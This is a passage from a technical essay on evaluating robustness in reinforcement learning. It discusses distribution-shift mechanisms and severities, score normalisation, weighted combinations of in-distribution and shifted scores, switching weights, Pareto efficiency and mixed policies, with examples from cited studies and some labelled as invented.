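DQN did best with moving obstacles and worst with the displaced view, while PPO did the opposite. Results varied widely between runs, so A2C's place in the middle is uncertain, but the gap between DQN and PPO exceeds 0.3 in both cases.

The ranking of robust methods also changes with the mechanism of the shift. In the RobustRLlib tests on the hopper, DR-SAC led the online methods under changed dynamics and delayed signals, while ATLA-SA-PPO, an extension of ATLA, led under observation and action shifts. ATLA-SA-PPO's training targets only observations, so the shift a method is designed for does not fully predict where it will do well. A claim of robustness should therefore name the mechanisms tested, and an S that pools several mechanisms should come with a separate score for each.

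### How large the change is

Two perturbations of the same numerical size can differ in severity. In published tests of PPO on HalfCheetah, which Wibowo and colleagues re-examined, the return without noise was 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 lowered it to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. But 0.10 may be large for a sensor reading and small for a motor command, so these results do not prove that observation errors are more harmful in general.

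Severity labels are also hard to compare across tasks. In RobustRLlib, the mildest level for motor gearing is 0.9 or 1.1 times nominal on the hopper, but 0.4 times nominal on a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The size of the change in the input is also a poor guide to how much performance will fall. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, a network that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. The strongest blur changed the images by 13 per cent and reduced performance to a third of nominal. Altering the brightness changed the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

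Measurements from the real machine are a better basis for choosing severities. Logs from the robot in this test showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. These values are the second of the benchmark's four levels, so the tests include both milder and harsher conditions.

Without such measurements, testing at a range of severities is safer than testing at one, because the gap between methods can depend on the severity. In the main RobustRLlib tests, robust methods led standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe.

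Testing one change at a time also doesn't fully show how a method handles several changes at once. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online method and their strongest offline method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, under combinations of shifts taken from real robot projects. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its component shifts did alone, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

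### Whether the policy goes on learning

If a policy keeps learning after the conditions change, its score depends on how fast it learns as well as on how robust it was. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution generalisation, where conditions change between training and testing, from non-stationary adaptation, where they change while the policy is still learning. The simplest rule for S is to freeze the network's parameters before testing. A frozen policy with a memory can still adjust to a heavy load during an episode, which is classed as out-of-distribution generalisation in their taxonomy.

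The grid-world results above measure adaptation, so they are little evidence of how frozen policies would have done. The study reports the change in success rate at the first episode after each shift, but its success rates are averages over the previous 50 episodes, so one failure can lower them by at most 0.02. DQN's average fell by that much when the starting position changed, and later dropped to 0.29. A separate batch of test episodes with learning switched off would measure the immediate effect properly. To measure the recovery that follows, Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score, which serves a different purpose from S.

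Reward shifts need different treatment because a frozen policy does not use the reward to choose its actions. Changing the reward rule therefore changes the policy's measured return but not its behaviour. For this reason, Chen and colleagues corrupted the reward during training and tested the resulting policies under nominal conditions. This test measures tolerance of bad feedback and gives another in-distribution score, which can be higher than the score from training without corruption. In the HalfCheetah tests, PPO reached a return of 6,812 after training with noisy rewards, compared with 5,751 without the noise.

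### Shifted tests for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and other reasoning problems, often by rewarding correct final answers. They usually test the model on held-out questions from the same source as the training questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined how much such a test reveals. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another copy, the oracle, directly on its test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap compares the two copies' accuracy on the test questions:

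OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 74.00 per cent as the oracle and 74.04 per cent after ordinary training, a gap of −0.05 per cent. When the researchers trained the model to imitate written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, the gap was about 35 per cent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues see the lack of a gap as a weakness of the benchmarks. It could also mean that this kind of training teaches the model little about individual questions. Training on only a tenth of the MATH training set raised the model's accuracy from 68.8 to 73.6 per cent. Under either explanation, the held-out questions are similar enough to the training questions to belong in I, and S should use questions deliberately chosen to differ from the training questions.

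In one of the study's stress tests, the researchers trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested every model on all five levels. Training carried over well from hard problems to easy ones but poorly from easy to hard. The five models' overall averages were nearly identical, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

Another test varies the distance in meaning from the training questions. After training on 2,000 closely related problems, the seven-billion-parameter model answered five sets of 80 problems, each set further from the training problems than the last. Its accuracy changed by +7.25, +6.50, +5.00, +1.25 and −2.50 percentage points from its level before this training. The drop on the furthest set is only two problems in 80, so the steady decline across the sets is stronger evidence than that drop. On its own, the average change of +3.5 points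 would look like a general improvement.

A third test replaces a mathematical rule with an invented one, such as a new order of operations, and counts an answer as correct only if it follows the invented rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8 per cent on ordinary problems to 41.2 per cent on these. The comparison does not include the model before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that the training caused the weakness. Unfamiliar rules may simply make the problems harder.

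A language model's initial state is the question, so harder or less familiar questions change that state. An invented rule also changes which answers earn reward.

### From many tests to one shifted score

The plain average gives every test equal weight, so factors with more tests count for more. If a benchmark has eight tests of altered gravity and two of altered friction, gravity gets 80 per cent of the weight. Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the tests of each factor first, then the factors within each task, and then the tasks.

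The minimum is the score in the worst tested condition. The true worst-case score may be lower, because conditions between or beyond the tested ones may be worse. Adding a test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minima from different sets of tests are not comparable.

An average can also give more weight to severe tests. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, a paper on a robust offline method of that name, define two summaries. For N tests in order of increasing severity, with scores R₁ to R_N, they are

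robust score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

weighted robust score = 2(1·R₁ + 2·R₂ + … + N·R_N) / (N(N + 1)).

With five tests, the weights in the second formula run from 1/15 for the mildest to 5/15 for the most severe.

On HalfCheetah with random observation errors, the non-robust method EDAC beat RORL on the plain score, 59.2 to 58.6, but lost on the weighted score, 57.0 to 57.4. The differences are tiny, but changing the formula is enough to reverse the order. SAC-10, a simpler method, beat both, with a plain score of 60.1 and a weighted score of 57.9. Yang, Bai and colleagues also tested four attacks in which the attacker chooses the errors instead of drawing them at random, and RORL came first on both scores under each attack. The attack sizes run from 0 to 0.3. A test at size 0 has no shift, so it belongs in I and not in S.

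You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the user decide how much a policy's worst conditions count. Their User-Oriented Robustness metric ranks the environments separately for each policy. The ranking function h(π, e) is the probability that a randomly drawn environment gives policy π a return no higher than environment e does. It is close to 0 for the policy's worst environments and reaches 1 for its best. A preference function f then turns the rank into a weight:

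f(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)^k

score = E[ f(h(π, e)) · J(π, e) ],

where J(π, e) is the expected return in environment e and the average runs over the environments. At k = 0 all environments count equally and the score is the plain average. As k grows, the score approaches the minimum.

The same idea works for a finite table of tests. For n equally likely tests in order from the policy's worst score (j = 1) to its best (j = n), the weight of test j is the area under f between (j − 1)/n and j/n:

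(1 − (j − 1)/n)^(k+1) − (1 − j/n)^(k+1).

With five tests and k = 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. If some conditions are more common than others, each test's slice is as wide as its probability.

These summaries can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose a walking robot carries five loads of increasing weight. Policy C performs worse as the load grows. Policy D was trained only with heavy loads, so its gait suits them and works badly with light ones. The scores are invented.

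| Test or summary | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Load 1 (lightest) | 90 | 35 |
| Load 2 | 80 | 45 |
| Load 3 | 70 | 60 |
| Load 4 | 50 | 75 |
| Load 5 (heaviest) | 30 | 85 |
| Plain average | **64.0** | 60.0 |
| Minimum | 30.0 | **35.0** |
| Average weighted by severity | 54.0 | **68.7** |
| User-oriented, k = 1 | **52.0** | 49.6 |
| User-oriented, k = 3 | 41.1 | **41.4** |

Weighting by severity strongly favours D, because D scores best with the heaviest loads. The user-oriented score gives the most weight to each policy's own worst tests, which for D are those with the lightest loads, so C is ahead at k = 1. At k = 3 the score is closer to the minimum, and D is slightly ahead. Using the minimum means comparing C's score with the heaviest load to D's score with the lightest.

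If the evaluator knows how often each load occurs, an average weighted by those frequencies estimates the expected return in use. The minimum is more suitable when poor performance under any single condition is unacceptable and the tests cover the plausible conditions. Giving severe tests extra weight needs a separate reason, for example that failures under heavy loads cause more damage than the return reflects. Publishing the score of every test lets readers summarize the results differently.

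A summary over severities can also contain a hidden weight on the reference conditions. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates language models under feedback that ranges from ideal (α = 0) to the worst case for each policy (α = 1). For a given policy, the loss L, where lower is better, changes in a straight line:

L(α) = (1 − α)L(0) + αL(1).

The paper's summary score is the average loss at α = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. These α values have a mean of 0.75, so the score equals 0.25·L(0) + 0.75·L(1). The plain average over severities is therefore a weighted score with w = 0.75. Starting the average at 0.5 instead of 0 favours the robust method, which does worse than the standard one near ideal feedback and better towards the worst case.

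### A common scale for returns

A return means little without knowing what is achievable in the task. The usual remedy is to choose a low anchor R_min and a high anchor R_max and convert each return R to a score:

S = 100(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

The same formula and anchors convert the return in the reference conditions into I. Chen and colleagues and Yang, Bai and colleagues both use this formula, usually with a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. RobustRLlib's hopper anchors are −20.27 and 3,234.3, so a return of 1,000 scores 31. Its HalfCheetah anchors are −280.18 and 12,135, so the same return scores 10. This scaling makes it possible to average scores across tasks, whereas HalfCheetah would dominate an average of raw returns.

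If both conditions use the same anchors, a point of I and a point of S stand for the same amount of return. Suppose a heavier torso limits even a retrained expert to a return of 2,000 on the hopper, and a policy earns 1,900. The policy scores 59 with the common anchors, and 95 if R_max is set to 2,000 for the shifted condition. The score of 95 is useful for judging how well the policy handles the heavier robot, because it distinguishes a poor policy from a hard condition. But it is misleading in a weighted average with I, because a point of S would then stand for less return than a point of I.

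### Choosing the anchors

Not every task has a published expert, so for the high anchor Chen and colleagues also use the highest possible reward, the return at which a driving task counts as solved, or the nominal return of a reference algorithm. A score of 100 therefore means different things in different tasks. An anchor based on a reference algorithm also depends on how well someone trained that algorithm, so anyone comparing algorithms should publish the anchor's value and keep it fixed. Changing the anchors rescales I and S equally and leaves the ranking within one task unchanged, but it changes how much each task counts in an average over tasks.

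The best-performing method in the comparison is a poor choice of high anchor, because adding a better method would change all the scores. A random policy is a natural low anchor for walking, but in a task where doing nothing is safe, it may do worse than a policy that stands still.

### Clipping and negative returns

Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100, and clipping them to that range discards information. On one Walker2d dataset, RORL scored 121.2 and EDAC 114.7 in tests without observation errors, but clipping would give both 100. Clipping can also hide that a policy does worse than random. A policy that scores −30 and 50 in two tests averages 10, but clipping the −30 to 0 raises the average to 25. RobustRLlib leaves scores unclipped. If a few very large penalties would otherwise decide the result, the evaluator can set a floor in advance and report the scores with and without it.

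The formula works with negative returns. With Wibowo and colleagues' example bounds of −1,000 and 0, a return of −100 gives a score of 90. If a shift lowers the return to −200, the score falls to 80. Dividing the new return by the old one would give 2, as if performance had doubled. For measures where lower is better, such as tracking error, the numerator becomes R_max − R.

### Dividing by a baseline's score

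Some comparisons divide each method's score by a baseline's score in the same condition. This changes how much a point in one condition counts relative to a point in the other. In the opening example, policy A scored 90 at the standard mass and 40 with the battery pack, and policy B scored 84 and 70. With A as the baseline, A scores 100% in both conditions, and B scores 93.3% at the standard mass and 175% with the battery pack.

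At w = 0.1, B now leads by 101.5 to 100, whereas on the common scale A led by 85.0 to 82.6. Dividing the shifted scores by 40 and the in-distribution scores by 90 makes each original shifted point count 2.25 times as much relative to an in-distribution point, which gives the same ranking as w = 0.2 on the common scale. This hidden increase in the weight grows as the baseline's shifted score falls. If that score is close to zero, small differences between the other methods become enormous.

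Dividing by each method's own reference score raises a different problem, because it favours methods with low reference scores. In published driving tests, DrQ's return was about 38 in training and 23 in the hardest weather, a loss of 40 per cent. SRM's return fell from about 92 to 45, a loss of 51 per cent. DrQ kept a larger share of its return, but SRM's return in the hardest weather was still almost twice as high. Wibowo and colleagues report the original returns next to the percentages for this reason.

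## Computing the weighted average and finding where the ranking changes

Once I and S are on a common scale, two methods with different scores swap places at no more than one weight. Finding it takes two subtractions. Let a standard method score I₀ and S₀, and a robust method I₁ and S₁. The robust method's cost is the number of in-distribution points it loses, c = I₀ − I₁. Its gain is the number of shifted points it wins, g = S₁ − S₀. Putting both into W(w) = (1 − w)I + wS gives the robust method's lead:

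W₁(w) − W₀(w) = −(1 − w)c + wg = w(c + g) − c.

The lead is zero at the switching weight,

w = c / (c + g).

If c and g are both positive, the standard method has the higher weighted average below this weight, and the robust method has the higher one above it. In the opening example, varying the torso mass in training lowers the in-distribution score by 6 points (90 − 84) and raises the score under shift by 30 (70 − 40), so the policy trained that way scores higher when the weight is above 6/36, or about 0.167.

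The weight at which a robust method takes the lead depends only on the ratio of its gain under shift to its loss in distribution. It takes the lead at a weight of 0.5 if the gain equals the loss, 0.2 if the gain is four times the loss, and 0.1 if it is nine times the loss. The signs are worth checking before using the formula, because a robust method that gains under shift and loses nothing in distribution is ahead at every weight above zero, and one that loses in distribution and gains nothing under shift is behind at every weight below one.

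### Ranking four methods

Suppose four methods have the invented scores below. The last four columns give each method's weighted score and, in brackets, its rank.

| Method | I | S | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 95 (1) | 84 (1) | 67.5 (4) | 40 (4) |
| B | 85 | 65 | 85 (3) | 81 (3) | 75 (1) | 65 (1) |
| C | 90 | 50 | 90 (2) | 82 (2) | 70 (3) | 50 (3) |
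| D | 84 | 60 | 84 (4) | 79.2 (4) | 72 (2) | 60 (2) |

B scores 10 points lower than A on one measure and 25 points higher on the other, so the two tie at w = 10/35, or 0.286. D scores lower than B on both measures, so it ranks below B at every weight. D still ranks second at w = 0.5 and w = 1, which shows that a method can rank high without being the best choice at any weight.

A method is Pareto-efficient if no other method does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. A, B and C are Pareto-efficient, and D is not. However, C never ranks first, because it beats A only when w is above 0.333 and beats B only when w is below 0.25.

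The order of the four methods changes at five weights: 0.25, 0.286, 0.333, 0.355 and 0.375. Only the change at 0.286 affects first place. Method A is first just below 0.286 and last just above 0.355, so people who disagree only slightly about the weight can rank it at opposite ends.

The evaluator doesn't need to compare every pair in a longer list. The evaluator starts with the method that has the highest I, which wins at w = 0, and computes its switching weight against every method with a higher S. The method with the lowest switching weight is the next winner. The evaluator repeats this step from each new winner until no method has a higher S. Starting from A, the switching weights are 0.286 for B, 0.333 for C and 0.355 for D, so B is the next winner. The search ends there because no method has a higher S than B.

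A graph gives the same answer. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) plots each policy's weighted score against the weight, which gives one straight line per policy. The highest line at each weight forms what the survey calls the upper surface, which bends only where the highest-scoring policy changes. In the four-method example, A's line is highest up to a weight of 0.286, and B's is highest after that. C's line passes just under the bend, where A and B both score 79.3 and C scores 78.6.

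### Why C never comes first

C's position can be explained with another graph, which plots each method as a point with I on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − w)/w. If a line with that slope moves in from the upper right, the first point it touches is the winner at that weight. At w = 0.286 the slope is −2.5, and the line touches A and B together.

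At I = 90, the line from A to B has a height of 52.5. C's shifted score is only 50, so C lies below the line, and at every weight either A or B has a higher weighted average than C. C is still Pareto-efficient, because neither A nor B beats it on both scores.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the same geometry to compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes such as fraudulent and legitimate. They plot the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. The slope of an equal-performance line depends on how common each class is and how costly each error is. If negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one and both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a missed positive instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, with the same class ratio, the slope is 1/5. A classifier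 is optimal for some combination of costs and class frequencies only if it lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the points. One of their example classifiers is never optimal because it lies off the hull, although no single other classifier is better than it everywhere.

C would win at some weights if its shifted score were above 52.5. Suppose it scores 90 in distribution and 56 under shift. C is then 5 points below A in distribution and 16 above it under shift, so C overtakes A at a weight of 5/21, or 0.238. B is 5 points below C in distribution and 9 above it under shift, so B overtakes C at 5/14, or 0.357. C wins between these weights, including at 0.286, where A and B tie and C leads both by exactly one point.

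### Choosing between A and B at random

With the original scores, a user can do better than C by combining the other two methods. If a fair coin decides before each episode whether the robot runs A or B, the expected scores are the averages of theirs:

I = (95 + 85)/2 = 90

S = (40 + 65)/2 = 52.5.

This mixture has the same in-distribution score as C and a shifted score 2.5 points higher. A biased coin that runs B 40 per cent of the time gives (91, 50), and any share of B from 40 to 50 per cent beats C on at least one score and is no worse on the other. At any given weight, no mixture beats both A and B, because its weighted score is an average of theirs.

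The calculation assumes that S is an average and that the goal is good average performance over many episodes. A delivery company could choose between policies A and B on each trip, or install A on half of its robots and B on the other half. Strictly alternating between the policies would work as well as choosing by coin flip if the conditions don't follow the same pattern.

The mixture is not a real option if a robot can store only one policy, if a regulator has approved only one, or if the policies are for a single mission. In a single mission the expected scores are still 90 and 52.5, but the user gets either A or B. Choosing at random can also be unacceptable in itself. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* warns, for example, that tossing a coin may be inappropriate in clinical treatment. Grand-Clément adds that a random choice of treatment may be hard to explain to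 practitioners.

If mixing is ruled out, C remains Pareto-efficient, but no weighted average will select it, so a user who prefers C to both A and B needs a different score. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a learner must pick one of several options, each scored on several objectives. Weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-efficient options when the choice must be deterministic, but recover all of them when it can be random.

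Tossing the coin at every time step, instead of once before each episode, could make a robot switch gaits in mid-stride, fall over and score worse than it would with either gait alone. If the robot can detect which condition holds, it can run A in the reference conditions and B in the shifted ones without tossing a coin. This would score (95, 65), better than all four methods.

### Mixing when S is a minimum

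If S is the lowest score over several shifted conditions, averaging two methods' values of S can understate how well their mixture does. Suppose the tests cover a heavy load and a slippery floor, with these results:

| Policy | Heavy load | Slippery floor | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| A or B with equal probability | 60 | 67.5 | 60 |
| B two-thirds of the time, otherwise A | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

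A and B have the same minimum scores as before, but choosing between them with a fair coin now gives a minimum of 60 instead of 52.5, because their worst conditions differ and each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Running B two-thirds of the time and A the rest gives an I of 88.3 and an S of 66.7, which beats B on both scores. The improved version of C beat both A and B at some weights, but this mixture beats it at every weight above about 0.135.

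The values in the table apply when the load and the floor do not depend on the coin. If an opponent sees which policy is running and then chooses the condition, A always runs under the heavy load and B always runs on the slippery floor, so the fair coin's score falls back to 52.5. If S means the lowest score of any policy the robot might run in any condition, the mixture gets 40. An evaluator who allows mixtures therefore has to state which minimum applies, and needs the score in each condition as well as the minimum.

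Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, optimise a weighted score of this kind:

(1 − χ) · average score + χ · minimum over conditions of the expected score.

Their χ plays the role of w, and the user can choose any distribution of conditions for the average. The minimum is taken after averaging over the policy's random choice, so the worst condition is the one where the mixture as a whole performs worst.

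They tested the idea on a simulated self-driving car approaching a slower human-driven car that might steer to either side. With χ = 1, the best deterministic policy was to brake and stay behind, because the other car could block whichever side the self-driving car was certain to take. The best mixed policy chose at random between passing on the left and on the right. In 1,000 simulated runs of ten seconds, the car overtook 408 times with the mixed policy and never with the deterministic one. Its average final position along the road was 169.4 metres with the mixed policy and 123.1 metres with the deterministic one.

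Sessa and colleagues also tried χ = 0.8, with the remaining weight on the case where the human driver goes straight ahead. The mixture then favoured passing on the right, while the deterministic solution was still to stay behind. This result depends on the other driver not knowing the outcome of the random choice. Sessa and colleagues computed the scores with a formula that rewarded progress and penalised leaving the road or getting too close, and left scores from real users for future work.

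### Rescaling one of the scores

Dividing scores by a baseline's, as in the walking-robot example, changes how much each point of performance under shift counts, and so changes the weight at which the ranking switches. Adding the same number to every method's S doesn't change that weight, which depends only on the differences between methods' scores.

In the four-method example, suppose an evaluator divides each column by A's score in it, so that A scores 1 on both measures. B then scores 85/95 = 0.895 in distribution, which is 0.105 lower than A, and 65/40 = 1.625 under shift, which is 0.625 higher. The weight at which A and B tie falls from 0.286 to 0.144. At w = 0.2, A drops from first to last, scoring 1.000 against 1.041 for B, 1.008 for C and 1.007 for D.

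In general, dividing I by a and S by b, and then using the weight w, gives the same ranking as using this weight on the original scores:

effective weight = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

With a = 95 and b = 40, a stated weight of 0.1 works like 0.21, 0.2 like 0.37, and 0.5 like 0.70.

Evaluators also commonly rescale each column so that the worst method in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. Here the in-distribution scores span 11 points and the shifted scores span 25, which moves the tie between A and B to 0.476. If the evaluator drops D, the lowest in-distribution score becomes 85, the span shrinks to 10 points, and the tie moves to 0.5. Including D can therefore change whether A or B wins, even though D can never win itself. Using the same fixed anchors for both columns avoids this problem.

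### Finding the best policy for every weight

So far, the candidates have been a few finished methods. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, instead search through all possible policies for a problem whose model they know. For each policy π they compute the nominal return P(π) and the worst-case return R(π). They then look for the policy that maximises

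(1 − w)P(π) + wR(π).

Their paper puts the weight λ on the nominal return, so w = 1 − λ.

In the main part of the paper, the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The uncertainty set limits the rewards in each state separately, and the policy may choose its actions at random. Under these conditions, solving the problem for every weight finds all the Pareto-efficient policies.

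The reason is that no efficient policy can be in C's position. Suppose one policy has a nominal return of 10 and a worst-case return of 2, and another has 6 for both. An equal mixture has a nominal return of 8. Its worst-case return is at least 4, because under any set of rewards the first policy returns at least 2 and the second at least 6. Mixtures of two policies therefore lie on or above the straight line between them, and any policy below such a line is not efficient. Every efficient policy is on the outer boundary, where a line touches it, and the line's slope gives a weight at which the policy is optimal.

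Conversely, the winning policy is efficient for every weight w strictly between 0 and 1, because any policy that was better on one return and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted score. This argument fails at w = 0, where two policies can tie for the highest nominal return even though one has a lower worst-case return. The same can happen at w = 1 with the two returns swapped.

Xu and Mannor don't need to solve the problem separately for each of the infinitely many weights. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its nominal return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the problem becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem whose solutions lie at the corners of a many-sided shape. The algorithm starts at the corner with the best worst-case return, where w = 1. It then moves to the neighbouring corner that gains the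 most nominal return per unit of worst-case return lost, and repeats this until the nominal return cannot rise further. This is the same search as the one through the list of methods described above, but in the opposite direction. The algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, which can grow exponentially in theory, but the method usually works well in practice.

### The machine-maintenance example

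Xu and Mannor applied the algorithm to a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps it running. A machine that keeps running may move to the next state of wear, and in the last state the operator must replace it. Both the running cost and the uncertainty about that cost rise with wear. In state h of n, the true cost may differ from the nominal one by up to 2h/n. Waiting longer to replace the machine therefore exposes the operator to costs that are less certain.

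The results are total costs, so lower is better:

| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best for nominal cost (w = 0) | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Best for worst-case cost (w = 1) | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, a change of about 12 per cent in each. If only these two policies were available, the switching weight would be 1.97/5.57, or 0.354. The algorithm also finds the efficient policies between them, so an operator with a weight near 0.354 can choose one of those instead.

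To test the policies under less extreme conditions, Xu and Mannor drew the running costs at random 300 times for each policy, uniformly from the allowed ranges. They summarised the results with a formula that gives the ordinary average at α = 1 and puts more weight on the highest costs as α grows. Policies chosen mainly for nominal cost did well at small values of α and worse at large ones. The nominal costs were exactly right on average in this test, so the policies with more weight on the worst case helped by making very high totals less likely, not by correcting an error in the model.

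### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The method is hard to extend to uncertain transition probabilities, which are the usual concern with a heavier torso or a slippery floor. Xu and Mannor show why with a small example. An agent starts on one of two paths with equal probability. The upper path leads straight to a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but to a junction in the worst case. The lower path always leads to the junction. At the junction, the safe action gives 5, while the risky action gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

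Suppose w = 0.5. If the agent reaches the junction by the lower path, the risky action averages (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and the safe one averages 5, so the risky action is better. If it arrives by the upper path, the worst case must hold, because the upper path never reaches the junction in the nominal case. The risky action then gives 4 and the safe one 5, so the safe action is better. The best action at the junction therefore depends on which path the agent took, even though the state is the same.

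| Policy at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | W(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after the upper path, risky after the lower | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

A policy that chooses at random without regard to the path can't score above 6.5. The policy that remembers the path has the highest weighted score at weights strictly between 0 and 0.75, and the always-safe policy has the highest above 0.75.

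In this example, a policy without memory is optimal for either the nominal return or the worst-case return alone. When the objective combines the two, the agent needs memory because its history contains evidence about which model is true. A network that sees only the current state may therefore miss the best compromise, however well it is trained. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem is intractable in general because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

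Grand-Clément shows that weighted sums still recover the efficient policies when there is a finite list of environments with different transition probabilities and policies may use their whole history. A single policy can then reproduce the effect of tossing a coin at the start to choose between two others. At each step, it looks at the actions taken so far and gives more influence to whichever of the two policies was more likely to have taken them. For example, if the coin is fair and the first action is one that the first policy takes 90 per cent of the time and the second takes 10 per cent of the time, the first policy gets 90 per cent of the influence at the next step. The combined policy's return in every environment is exactly the average of the two policies' returns, so the set of achievable scores is convex.

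How hard it is to find a policy that maximises the weighted average depends on how the two environments differ. If only their rewards differ, they can be combined into one ordinary decision process with weighted-average rewards, which standard algorithms can solve. If their transition probabilities differ, maximising even an equally weighted average of the two returns is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

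### Weighted sums and worst-case objectives

A robust objective that maximises the lower of two returns doesn't require choosing a weight, but it finds fewer of the efficient policies. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons, only one of which works. Button 1 works on machine 1 and gives a reward of 1, while button 2 works on machine 2 and gives a reward of 4. The agent doesn't know which machine it has, and each failed press halves the value of later rewards.

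| Policy | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always press button 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always press button 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Toss a coin once, then keep to that button | 0.5 | 2 |
| Toss a coin before every press | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Press button 1, then button 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Press button 2, then button 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last two policies use memory, and together they beat all the others. With machine 1 as the reference condition and machine 2 as the shift, switching from the fifth policy to the sixth lowers performance by 0.5 on machine 1 and raises it by 2 on machine 2. The fifth policy has the higher weighted sum when w, the weight on the shift, is below 0.2, and the sixth has the higher sum when w is above 0.2. At 0.2 the two policies and every mixture of them tie.

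The worst-case objective selects the fifth policy, whose lower return is 1, and never the sixth, whose lower return is 0.5. It also fails to penalize some wasted reward. Pressing button 1 twice before trying button 2 earns 1 on either machine, so the worst-case objective rates it as highly as the fifth policy, which earns twice as much on machine 2. Any weight strictly between 0 and 1 would score the fifth policy higher. Grand-Clément proves that at least one worst-case optimum is always Pareto-efficient when the set of achievable returns is compact (closed and bounded), but an algorithm may return one that is not. A simple remedy is to keep the optimal policy with the highest total return.

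The lower of I and S is the lowest value that W(w) takes at any weight from 0 to 1. Maximising this lower score is like letting an opponent choose the weight after seeing the policy. In the four-method example, S is the lower score for all four methods, so the opponent would always choose w = 1 and B would win.

### A short list of trained methods

Comparing trained methods tells us much less than Xu and Mannor's full set of policies. Their winner at a given weight is the best of all policies for a known model. B scores highest of the four methods at w = 0.5, but a policy that nobody trained may score higher. The full set also offers many compromises, whereas the short list switches from A to B at w = 0.286, losing 10 in-distribution points and gaining 25 shifted points in one step. A jump this large is a reason to look for a method in between.

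You can also list the efficient policies without using weights. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues, 2017) does this for problems in which each transition probability lies within a known range. It considers only policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and scores each policy on its worst, average and best case. Its exact algorithm starts with any policy, changes the action in one state at a time, and discards a changed policy if it is worse than the one it came from. The algorithm repeats this once for each state and keeps the policies that no other policy beats.

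Such a list includes policies in C's position, which weighted sums miss, but it can be enormous. Three actions and ten states already give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies to consider, and the number of efficient ones can also grow exponentially. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues therefore also propose a faster method that finds only some of the policies and doesn't guarantee that the ones it finds are all efficient. They argue that a subset spread evenly over the range of scores is enough in practice.

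For trained networks, the nearest equivalent is to train the same robust method at several strengths, for example with wider ranges of torso mass or a stronger adversary, and plot each result as a point. As Provost and Fawcett note for classifiers, each new point either extends the outer boundary or can never be optimal. Evaluators who rank methods only by weighted averages can discard the points inside the boundary, but those who may later use another score, or who take S as a minimum and allow mixtures, should keep them.

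## Choosing the weight

Methods A and B in the four-method example tie at w = 0.286, so a user choosing between them has to decide whether w is above or below that value. That depends on what the weight represents. It can be the share of episodes that take place in shifted conditions, with or without an adjustment for how much those episodes matter, or it can measure how much the user distrusts the simulator.

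### The weight as a frequency

If a share p of all episodes takes place in shifted conditions, setting w = p makes W the expected score per episode. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of this kind, called weighted robust accuracy, for road-sign classifiers. It averages the accuracy on ordinary images and the accuracy on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause mistakes, weighting each by the probability of receiving that kind of image.

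For robots that carry a battery pack on one trip in twenty, w is 0.05. Method A then scores 92.25 and method B scores 84.

W predicts performance in use only if S is an average that weights each shifted condition by how often it occurs, and the reference conditions match the remaining episodes. The share p must also be the same for every method. It will differ if one gait wears out the joints faster than another, or if attackers prefer to target the weaker method. Each method then needs its own p, and the usual formula for the switching weight no longer applies.

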